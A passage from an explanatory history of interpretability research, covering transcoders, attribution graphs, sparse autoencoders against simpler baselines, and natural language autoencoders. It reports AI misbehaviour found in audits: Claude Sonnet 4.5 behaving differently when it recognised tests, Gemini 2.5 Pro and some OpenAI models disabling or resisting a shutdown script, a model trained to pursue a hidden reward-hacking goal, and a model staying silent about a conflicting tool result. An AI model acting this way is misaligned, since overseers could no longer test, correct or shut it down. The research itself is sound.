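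Their remedy was BatchTopK, developed for autoencoders a few months earlier. It limits the number of active features and does not penalize the length of their directions, so it creates no pressure to shrink a weak direction to zero. Splitting a shared feature also becomes wasteful because it uses two of the permitted active features.

They then added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how closely the output matched the chat model's. With BatchTopK, the half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens they measured, compared with 6% for the other half. With the original penalty, the features that looked most chat-specific did no better than the rest, and sometimes worse.

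Minder and colleagues did not test Claude 3 Sonnet, so their result casts doubt on the earlier count without showing how much of it was wrong. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the better crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part it captured. The better crosscoder also cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that has started to respond to different texts. Researchers could keep the crosscoder and change only its sparsity rule, but anyone who had built on the division into three groups had to recheck their results.

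### Cross-layer transcoders

The crosscoder note had briefly described a combination of the two ideas, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed into a full method the following March. Like a transcoder, a cross-layer transcoder predicts what MLP layers compute. Like a crosscoder, it lets one feature act in many layers. For layer l, with residual stream xₗ and MLP output yₗ, it computes:

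aₗ = JumpReLU(Wₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D(1,l)a₁ + D(2,l)a₂ + … + D(l,l)aₗ

Here D(k,l) holds the directions that features in layer k write to the MLP output of layer l. The loss adds up the squared errors across layers and includes a penalty for each active feature:

Σ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off, so strengthening an already strongly active feature adds almost nothing to the penalty. The method keeps the autoencoder's encoder and sparse dictionary, with the JumpReLU threshold from 2024.

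Ameisen and colleagues demonstrated the advantage with a prompt that asks which country is to Copenhagen as Croatia is to Zagreb. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the explanation included a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer. The shorter explanation is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the per-layer version, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other across layers, and if this also happens in the original model, the shorter explanation leaves it out.

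### Building an attribution graph

The method for building an attribution graph, which covers one output on one prompt, extends Dunefsky and colleagues' calculation of connections between features.

Researchers first build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's features for the MLP neurons. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

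A copy that disagrees with the original model half the time is not good enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers adjust it to fit the prompt they are studying. They run the original model on that prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information each token position takes from the others. They also record the numbers used for normalization, in which the model divides its activations to keep them on a similar scale. These quantities normally depend on the activations, but the researchers hold them fixed, so copying information between positions or rescaling it becomes multiplication by a constant.

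The researchers also add error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reconstruct. If an MLP layer's true output in some direction is 3.0 and the features provide 2.6, the error node provides the remaining 0.4. These corrections make the adjusted copy match the original exactly on this prompt, but it may still reach the answer in a different way.

The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the possible output tokens. Each edge's value is the source's activation times a weight, as in the example where 2 × 0.6 gave 1.2. The weight now combines all direct routes between two features, including those through frozen attention layers. If the later feature also receives −0.5 from another feature and 0.3 from an error node, its total input is 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.0. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.7, the feature is active with a value of 1.0, and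 the three edges account for all of it.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges and scale each node's inputs to add up to 1, then estimate how much each node influences the output along all paths. If feature A supplies half of feature B's input, and B supplies 40% of the output's input, then A's influence along that path is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A completeness score measures how much of the nodes' input comes from features rather than errors. In one example, light pruning left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

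Finally, a person groups similar features and tests the resulting explanation on the original model. The usual test reverses the values of a group of features and checks whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but much worse over several layers.

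Some of these tests are weaker than they appear. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. The procedure also holds activations fixed within the range, so some direct effects on other features agree with the graph automatically. Changes in the model's output are better evidence.

### What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was selling at the time. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized the answer from a similar sentence, or first worked out that the state was Texas.

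The graph contained both a shortcut from Dallas to Austin and a path through features for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because the swap would not be expected to change the answer to California's capital if the model relied only on the memorized shortcut.

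Another experiment looked at planning. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku completed the rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. Changing these features affected the final word only if the researchers did so at the line break. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model had not planned or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

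Arithmetic allowed a more exact check because the researchers could test every pair of numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit, which included a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Suppressing the features for the 6 made the model answer 98, as though it had kept the tens digit of 95 and taken the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers had also mislabelled several of these features when they relied only on the ordinary text that activated them, which suggests that labels are less reliable in less orderly domains.

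Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model computes. They show that certain mechanisms exist, but they are not a representative sample of how the model works.

Some of the failures occur because the method treats attention patterns as fixed, so its graphs cannot show why the model attended to one token and not another. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by looking for the word that followed "Aunt" before. The graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues conceded that older methods could explain this case and that their own might be seen as a kind of regression. The same problem arose with multiple-choice questions,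 where the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature marking the correct option, but not how the model identified that option.

Error nodes hid other computations. When the researchers gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when the explanation depends on a feature being off. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku invents a fact, a researcher needs to know what switched off the features for being unable to answer.

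A drawback of larger dictionaries is that they divide concepts more finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Grouping features by hand helps, but it takes time and depends on the researcher's judgement.

### Public tools and replications

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the public library Circuit Tracer on 29 May, two months after the papers. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, wrote the library, and Decode Research added it to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Users could make graphs for small open models in a browser, without their own hardware, and change feature values to test an explanation. They had made more than 7,000 graphs there by the time Lindsey and colleagues published their joint account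 with other organisations.

The joint account reports that replications reproduced many of the original findings. In Gemma 2 2B, a prompt about Dallas again activated features for Texas and then for Austin, alongside a shortcut that skipped the Texas step. Hanna and Mueller found features in a small Llama model that track where clauses end, and changing them altered how the model continued ambiguous sentences. These models were much smaller than Haiku, and the account describes their behaviours as often less exciting.

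The AI company Goodfire ran a more demanding test by applying the method to a mechanism that researchers already partly understood. Given a text that says a war lasted from 1711 to 17-something, GPT-2 small assigns higher probability to years after 11. Hanna and two co-authors had shown in 2023 that certain neurons suppress years earlier than the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports that a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features found relevant features without researchers specifying what to look for, but the roles of these features differed from those of the neurons. Some promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, while another contributed only for starting years between 6 and 14. The features do contribute to the right answer, but the narrow ones may be partly a product of sparse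 training, which favours specialized features.

The same doubt arose over addition. The joint account cites evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. The graphs instead show separate rules for particular pairs of digits. A transcoder can predict the right outputs and still break up the structure behind them. Each graph also describes only one calculation, such as 57 + 39, so researchers have to compare many graphs to find a general procedure.

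The joint work also tested how much the choice of transcoder matters. In GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones, though not dramatically, and per-layer transcoders take less compute to train. Adding a linear connection to per-layer transcoders improved their reconstructions but not the share of the computation that the graphs explained. Ameisen and colleagues had already pointed out that the same kind of graph could use other components, even ordinary neurons, and they expected better methods than their own to appear. Most of what someone learns about building and testing a graph therefore still applies when the transcoder changes.

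There is little evidence about who uses these tools in 2026. The users documented in 2025 were interpretability researchers at AI companies, non-profits and universities. The number of graphs on Neuronpedia does not indicate how many people use the method regularly, since one visitor can make dozens in an afternoon.

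## Sparse autoencoders tested against simpler methods, 2025

Before 2025, most of the evidence for sparse autoencoders came from studying them on their own, mainly how well they reconstructed a model's activations and how easy their features were to interpret. An autoencoder can do well on both and still be worse at a given task than a method that needs much less compute. In 2025, several groups therefore compared autoencoders with baselines, the simpler methods that a new one must beat to justify the extra compute.

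### Detecting harmful requests

One of these groups was Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had made scaling sparse autoencoders a main goal in April 2024. A year later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders would eventually help with hard problems such as spotting deception, they should already make some practical task easier. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, even when a prompt contains a jailbreak (wording designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse).

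The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. The researchers added jailbreaks to harmful requests and wrapped some requests in instructions that made them innocent, such as asking how many words the text contains. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and innocent instructions.

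Testing on unfamiliar prompts matters because a probe can learn a shortcut. In an early version of the data, only the harmless examples included questions. Suppose a probe adds 2 points for dangerous content and subtracts 3 for a question mark. It would do well on that data but score "How do I make a bomb?" at −1 and classify it as harmless.

Smith and colleagues expected autoencoders to help avoid such shortcuts. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation. A k-sparse probe uses only k of the autoencoder's features:

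score = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

If the autoencoder has a clean feature for danger, a probe limited to a few features should use it and have little capacity to fit anything else.

The ordinary probe generalized better than the sparse probe. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the sparse probe was almost perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat transcripts closed only about half of the gap.

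The autoencoder did not capture some of the necessary information. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on its reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The comparison was limited to one concept in one model, and the researchers had labels for that concept. The ordinary probe made almost no mistakes, so the task could reveal a weakness in autoencoders but could not show an advantage over the probe. The researchers had also found the question-mark shortcut by inspecting autoencoder features, and removing it from the data helped the ordinary probe too.

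The experiment also did not show why the sparse probe failed. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not have produced a good sparse probe. Or the autoencoder may have missed the relevant concepts or represented them badly. Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes.

### Probing and steering with known concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a similar comparison over a wide range of datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). According to Smith and colleagues, sparse probes rarely beat simpler methods, and did so mainly when many training labels were wrong and possibly when there was little data. The probes did better when the concept was simple and one of the autoencoder's features closely matched it.

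The choice of baseline made a large difference. A prompt has many tokens, and probes differ in how they combine information from them. If a feature has values of 0, 4 and 0 on three tokens, a probe that uses only the last token gets 0, while one that takes the maximum gets 4. An autoencoder probe that takes the maximum can beat an ordinary last-token probe because it uses more of the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues added ordinary probes that learn which tokens to attend to, the autoencoders' apparent advantage shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues contrast this with a more positive study by Gallifant and colleagues, which compared autoencoders with last-token probes, but they warn that the two studies differed in other ways too, so the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

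*AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), measures how well methods detect a chosen concept in Gemma 2 models and how well they steer the models to write about it. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. For detection, one of the best methods was the difference between two average activations, the simple alternative to a probe described earlier. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

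CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether researchers can make Llama 3.1 8B respond in a chosen language while staying relevant. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that a direction computed from the original activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for one computed from autoencoder features. The two methods worked best at different layers, so the features alone may not account for the difference.

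In all of these tests, the researchers named the concept in advance and had examples of it. The results are strong evidence against using an autoencoder as the first choice in that situation, but they provide little evidence about how well autoencoders reveal concepts that nobody has thought to look for.

### Interpretability scores for a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on the measures that had made autoencoders look good. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they trained autoencoders on ordinary language models and on versions with random weights. A random model has learned nothing about language, so a measure of learned concepts should give its autoencoder a low score. In several of the settings they tested, common measures gave similar scores to autoencoders trained on both kinds of model.

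One likely reason is that text has structure before any model processes it. Even a random network gives the word "Paris" its own vector, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Paris", and a language model can describe that feature correctly. Alain and Bengio had run into a similar problem when they probed an untrained network.

This means a high average score cannot establish that a trained model learned its features, but those features may still be meaningful. Evidence from changing a feature and observing the output, as Bricken and colleagues did with their Arabic feature, does not depend on these scores.

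Averages can also hide bad features. Suppose an autoencoder has 90 rare features that are easy to describe, each with a score of 0.9, and 10 common uninterpretable ones, each with a score of 0.1. The average is 0.82. If each rare feature is active on 0.1% of tokens and each common one on 50%, the average weighted by activity is 0.11. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting the weighted figure as well, because it better reflects what a researcher sees in typical text.

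Image models have the same measurement problem. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) adapted automated scoring of feature descriptions to images and checked it in a survey of human users. Standard measures such as reconstruction quality, sparsity and the similarity of dictionary directions correlated neither with this score nor with one another. Progress on one of these measures may therefore reveal little about whether people can understand the features.

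### DeepMind's change of priorities

After these tests, the DeepMind team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues wrote that the harmful-intent result alone would not have justified this change. They also cited the negative results on probing and steering, and a study by Farrell and colleagues that found switching off features was a poor way to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the successes that Smith and colleagues knew of for sparse autoencoders were in narrow or artificial settings.

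Smith and colleagues also worried about defects in the features themselves. One is absorption, in which a narrow feature replaces a broad one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might stay inactive on "snake" because a feature for snakes already carries that information. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active feature than for two. A researcher who relied on the broad feature would miss the word without knowing it. The Matryoshka autoencoder, a newer design that learns features at several nested levels of detail, had substantially reduced the problem. They wanted more work of this kind and had lost interest in small improvements to reconstruction at a given level of sparsity.

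The team speculated that the field had invested too much in autoencoders, and had similar doubts about transcoders and crosscoders. But it kept using autoencoders as a tool and did not rule out returning to research on them. Its next projects included comparing models before and after training and studying models that researchers had trained to deceive.

In a reply posted under the study, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment did not test what the team thought it did. Even if an autoencoder split activations into exactly the concepts a model uses, he would not expect a probe limited to a few of those concepts to handle unfamiliar prompts much better than an ordinary one. He thought the team had tested whether classifiers generalize better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. This is a question about interpretability in general, and the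 answer could be no however good the autoencoder was. He also thought researchers had shown poor judgement in choosing tasks, since they had little reason to expect interpretability to help with this one.

Marks considered it fairer to let a person read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his co-authors had done this with a classifier that predicted people's occupations from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the features related to gender without needing examples labelled by gender, which an ordinary probe would have required. But the simple baseline of deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks conceded that the task had been easier than he expected.

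A member of the DeepMind team answered that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so a large gap counts against autoencoders whatever its cause. Both points can be right. Marks's argument makes a bad sparse probe weaker evidence of a bad dictionary, but it gives someone who has labels and needs a detector no reason to train an autoencoder first.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

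The case for autoencoders is stronger when they are used for discovery. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

Obeso and Ferrando, for example, worked on a project about why models make up facts. While looking through autoencoder features, they came across some that seemed to mark whether the model could recall anything about a person or thing named in the text. Changing these features made the model invent an answer instead of responding that it didn't know, or respond that it didn't know the answers to easy questions. They could have found the same thing with a probe only if they had already suspected it and collected examples.

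In another experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and autoencoders helped researchers who did not know the goal to identify it. But searching the model's training data by meaning was a good baseline for this task too. The data contained some obviously suspicious documents, which might not be true in a real case.

Autoencoders can also reveal problems in a dataset, as they did with the question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues found one feature that predicted whether sentences were grammatical about as accurately as the labels in a standard dataset, because so many of those labels were wrong. But they could also find misleading patterns by looking at the texts that most activated an ordinary probe, without using an autoencoder. So there is good evidence that autoencoders can suggest useful hypotheses, but much less evidence that they do this better than simpler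 tools.

### The pragmatic position

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* applied the same reasoning to the team's whole research programme and explained why the team had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team judged that, in the six months after Bricken and colleagues' paper, it had learned little about whether autoencoders could make any activation interpretable. It had reduced the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful.

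The team now recommends proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for goals on future models. A good proxy task should be hard to solve without making progress on the real goal. A lie detection test, for example, would be a poor proxy if a detector could do well by spotting phrases such as "I should lie now", because that detector would miss a model that deceives more carefully.

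The team's main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model misbehaved in 0% of existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognized that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders did not beat it. Nanda (2025) used the same example in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The direction may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it caused the problem instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doubted this but agreed that researchers should check.

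The second recommendation is to try the simplest method first. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even after the user asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The DeepMind researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was unsure which of two instructions took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They did not need to examine its activations. Researchers at another organisation, Palisade, later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation does not cover every model.

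The team's most relevant claim for someone deciding what to learn is that certain kinds of experience carry over: changing activations, explaining particular cases of odd behaviour in depth, and testing several explanations when no correct answer is available. The team considers an experiment that changes one activation while ruling out other causes not very different from one that changes a single phrase in a prompt. Much of this is ordinary experimental design, which a psychologist or biologist would already know, and the team admits that such habits are not unique to interpretability. Its evidence comes from a selection of its own and its collaborators' projects, and it did not compare interpretability researchers with people from other backgrounds.

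The post recommends exploring out of curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a prediction to test. By contrast, according to DeepMind, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works without objective tasks as a guide, because Lindsey finds them useful only for checking a result at the end. The DeepMind team considers his group unusually successful, partly because it has early access to new models, which most academics lack, and can expect to find something interesting in them.

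### The case for full reverse-engineering

A few days later, Leo Gao, who had introduced TopK autoencoders to language-model research, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment provides a small clue, and several explanations may fit the clues. A proper debugger shows the program's state directly and can reveal assumptions the programmer did not know they had made. Gao also argues that a technique is more likely to keep working on future models if researchers understand why it works.

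Gao disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's actual values with values predicted from its written description and measure how much the model's performance drops. They can also remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Gao says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. The field therefore uses weaker versions, and he measures progress by how strict a test a method can pass.

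Gao's main evidence is that circuits have become simpler. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not explain the MLP layers. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they trained new models with very few connections to do this, while the 2022 work explained an existing model. Randomly chosen parts of the new models are also much harder to understand than the parts in the published circuits. Gao expects the approach to extend to existing models, but this is a guess.

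The two sides disagree most clearly about small models. Gao hopes to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, and apply what he learns to larger models. DeepMind's team thinks very small models differ so much from current systems that researchers may end up studying quirks that do not generalize, and it holds such projects to a higher standard. This disagreement matters for academics, who can most easily afford to study small models.

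Other researchers had a different objection to the pragmatic position. One critic argued in the comments under DeepMind's post that choosing projects by their expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the effects of their theories before developing them. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental steps. The interpretability researcher David Bau wrote a separate response called *In Defense of Curiosity*. The DeepMind team had partly anticipated this criticism. It accepted that some of the field should pursue open-ended work, but thought too many people already preferred it.

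Gao's critics questioned whether his goal is coherent. One commenter pointed out that a large model contains far more detail than any person could hold in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. If the goal is only to give more reliable answers than simpler methods do, the commenter saw little reason to distinguish it from pragmatic interpretability. A supporter replied that simple detectors may stop working once developers train models against them, because the models can learn to hide what the detectors look for. Deeper understanding might remain useful after such training, but nobody in the discussion had evidence that it would.

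### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, which covers 138 studies up to autumn 2026, explains much of the disagreement by separating kinds of success. An autoencoder may recover the right features, produce features that people can describe, reveal a computation the model really performs, or help with a practical task. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. For example, a feature can steer a model reliably while activating a pathway the model does not normally use.

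Tasks can also have opposite requirements. Removing information about a text's language may improve search across languages, but getting a model to reply in Italian requires strengthening that same kind of information. Results can also depend on small details, such as the prompt template. In one study of sentiment in Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder-based method improved results by 37 points with one template and 3 points with another.

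Their practical advice depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Detect a known property | A well-tuned linear probe or other supervised probe |
| Control a model's output | Directions computed from the original activations |
| Explain one particular computation | Neurons, attention heads or a replacement such as a transcoder |
| Explore, or ask many questions using one set of features | A sparse autoencoder |

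Researchers have demoted sparse autoencoders but have not abandoned them. Many of the studies in the survey are from 2026, and DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, a new public collection of trained autoencoders and related tools, three weeks after its pragmatic post. Lamsiyah and colleagues say the field still needs experiments that separate the value of the dictionary from that of the methods used with it. They propose keeping the data and labels fixed while varying the dictionary, the feature selection method, and the rule for when to intervene, with ordinary probes and directions as baselines.

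## Reading activations as words, and a challenge to superposition, 2026

With sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, researchers still have to label features. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that produce words instead: natural language autoencoders in May and the Jacobian lens in July. In October, one of the researchers who had introduced superposition argued that the field had misread the early evidence for it, and that most neurons can be understood as they are.

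### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also tries to rebuild an activation, but it passes the information through a short text instead of a list of feature values. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to do this together. The activation verbalizer receives an activation from the model under study and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor (AR) receives only that description and tries to recover the activation. If h is the activation and z is the description, training reduces the average of:

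‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained. If guessing the average activation every time gives an error of 0.8, an NLA with an error of 0.24 explains 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 70% of the variance.

Both models begin as copies of the one under study. The researchers prompt the verbalizer for a description and replace the vector of a placeholder in the prompt with the activation. They cut off the reconstructor at the layer the activation came from and fit a linear map that turns its last activation into the reconstruction.

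The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer can't be trained that way because it outputs discrete words. The researchers instead treat it as a policy and use the negative reconstruction error as its reward. For open models they used GRPO. In a simplified example, the verbalizer writes three descriptions of one activation, with errors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The average reward is −0.3, so the descriptions have advantages of −0.2, 0 and +0.2, and training makes the last one more likely. Someone who had learned GRPO for post-training would already know this part of the method.

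The loss does not require the description to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To address this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. After this stage alone, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80%. The descriptions also kept the style of Claude's summaries, so a description can sound like a thoughtful account of a model's reasoning whatever the activation contains.

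The two models could also have developed a private code in which ordinary words carried extra information. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the plain meaning of the text.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's researchers used NLAs when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation where it replied in Russian, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the user's message reached the word "vodka", the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response in the original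 language, and later found such examples.

In another test, they gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem. Words about deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

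The researchers also repeated the rhyming experiment from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. At the line break before the second line, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is causal evidence that the description captured something the model used, although some altered lines were incoherent.

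The most important use for safety was checking whether the model recognized tests without saying so, a problem that had also affected the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated a description for each, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model flagged any of the descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

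Counting a transcript as aware if any one of the 50 token descriptions is flagged can inflate the rate. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.5% of descriptions, independently of one another, 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = 22% of transcripts would count as aware. The low rate on ordinary conversations suggests that such errors are much rarer, so the comparison is more informative than either percentage alone. The measure also rose when the researchers steered the model towards believing it was in a test, and fell when they steered it the other way. But it missed cases in a blackmail scenario, where the rate was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly said it suspected a test, because the 50 tokens rarely included that passage.

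### An audit with a known answer

To test whether NLAs help an investigation, the researchers reused the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues had first trained this version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on fabricated documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on most of these biases while hiding why.

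An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with various sets of tools. It won if its report showed that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent won 12–15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the reason behind them. The researchers trained the NLA and the autoencoder only on generic text, not on the fabricated documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the model trained on them.

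This beats the baselines, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. When it could search the pretraining data, which contained the fabricated documents, search alone worked well and NLAs added nothing. NLAs did help when the agent could search both the pretraining and post-training data, because it then spent most of its effort on the post-training data and overlooked the documents.

The choice of layer also gave the NLA an advantage that a real audit might lack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the concept that connected them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

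### Fluent but false descriptions

Some claims in a description are about the text the model has read, so readers can check them against that text. In the rhyming example, a description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another description, produced for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, although reconstruction improved.

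Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. If a description mentions a plan to mislead a grader, the researchers have no record of the model's actual reasoning to compare it with. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* cautions that even an implausible description may be accurate. If the text is a baking recipe and the description is about dogs, the model could conceivably have represented dogs. The rules of thumb about themes and repetition come only from checkable claims and may not hold for claims that can't be checked.

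The verbalizer could also infer more than the activation contains. It is a full language model, so a hint of Russian in an activation might lead it to write a plausible story about the user's background. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, which leaves much less room for invention. The researchers therefore use NLAs to suggest explanations, which they then test with other methods, as they did with the rigged calculation tool.

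The compute that NLAs require limits how widely they can be used. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so running it on every token of a long transcript is impractical. The researchers released code and already trained NLAs for several open models, so academics can skip the training for those models, but they still need compute to generate descriptions.

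### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens, from 2020, turns an activation into words with much less compute. A model's last step multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to an activation from an earlier layer. It often produces nonsense in early layers, because it assumes that every layer represents concepts in the same way as the final layer.

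*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens to correct this. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of the final residual stream per small change in one number at layer ℓ. The researchers average these tables over about a thousand prompts, over token positions t, and over the same and all later positions t′:

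J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

They then use the result in place of all the remaining layers:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)h))

Here W is the model's own scoring matrix and norm is its rescaling step. If J(ℓ) leaves every activation unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

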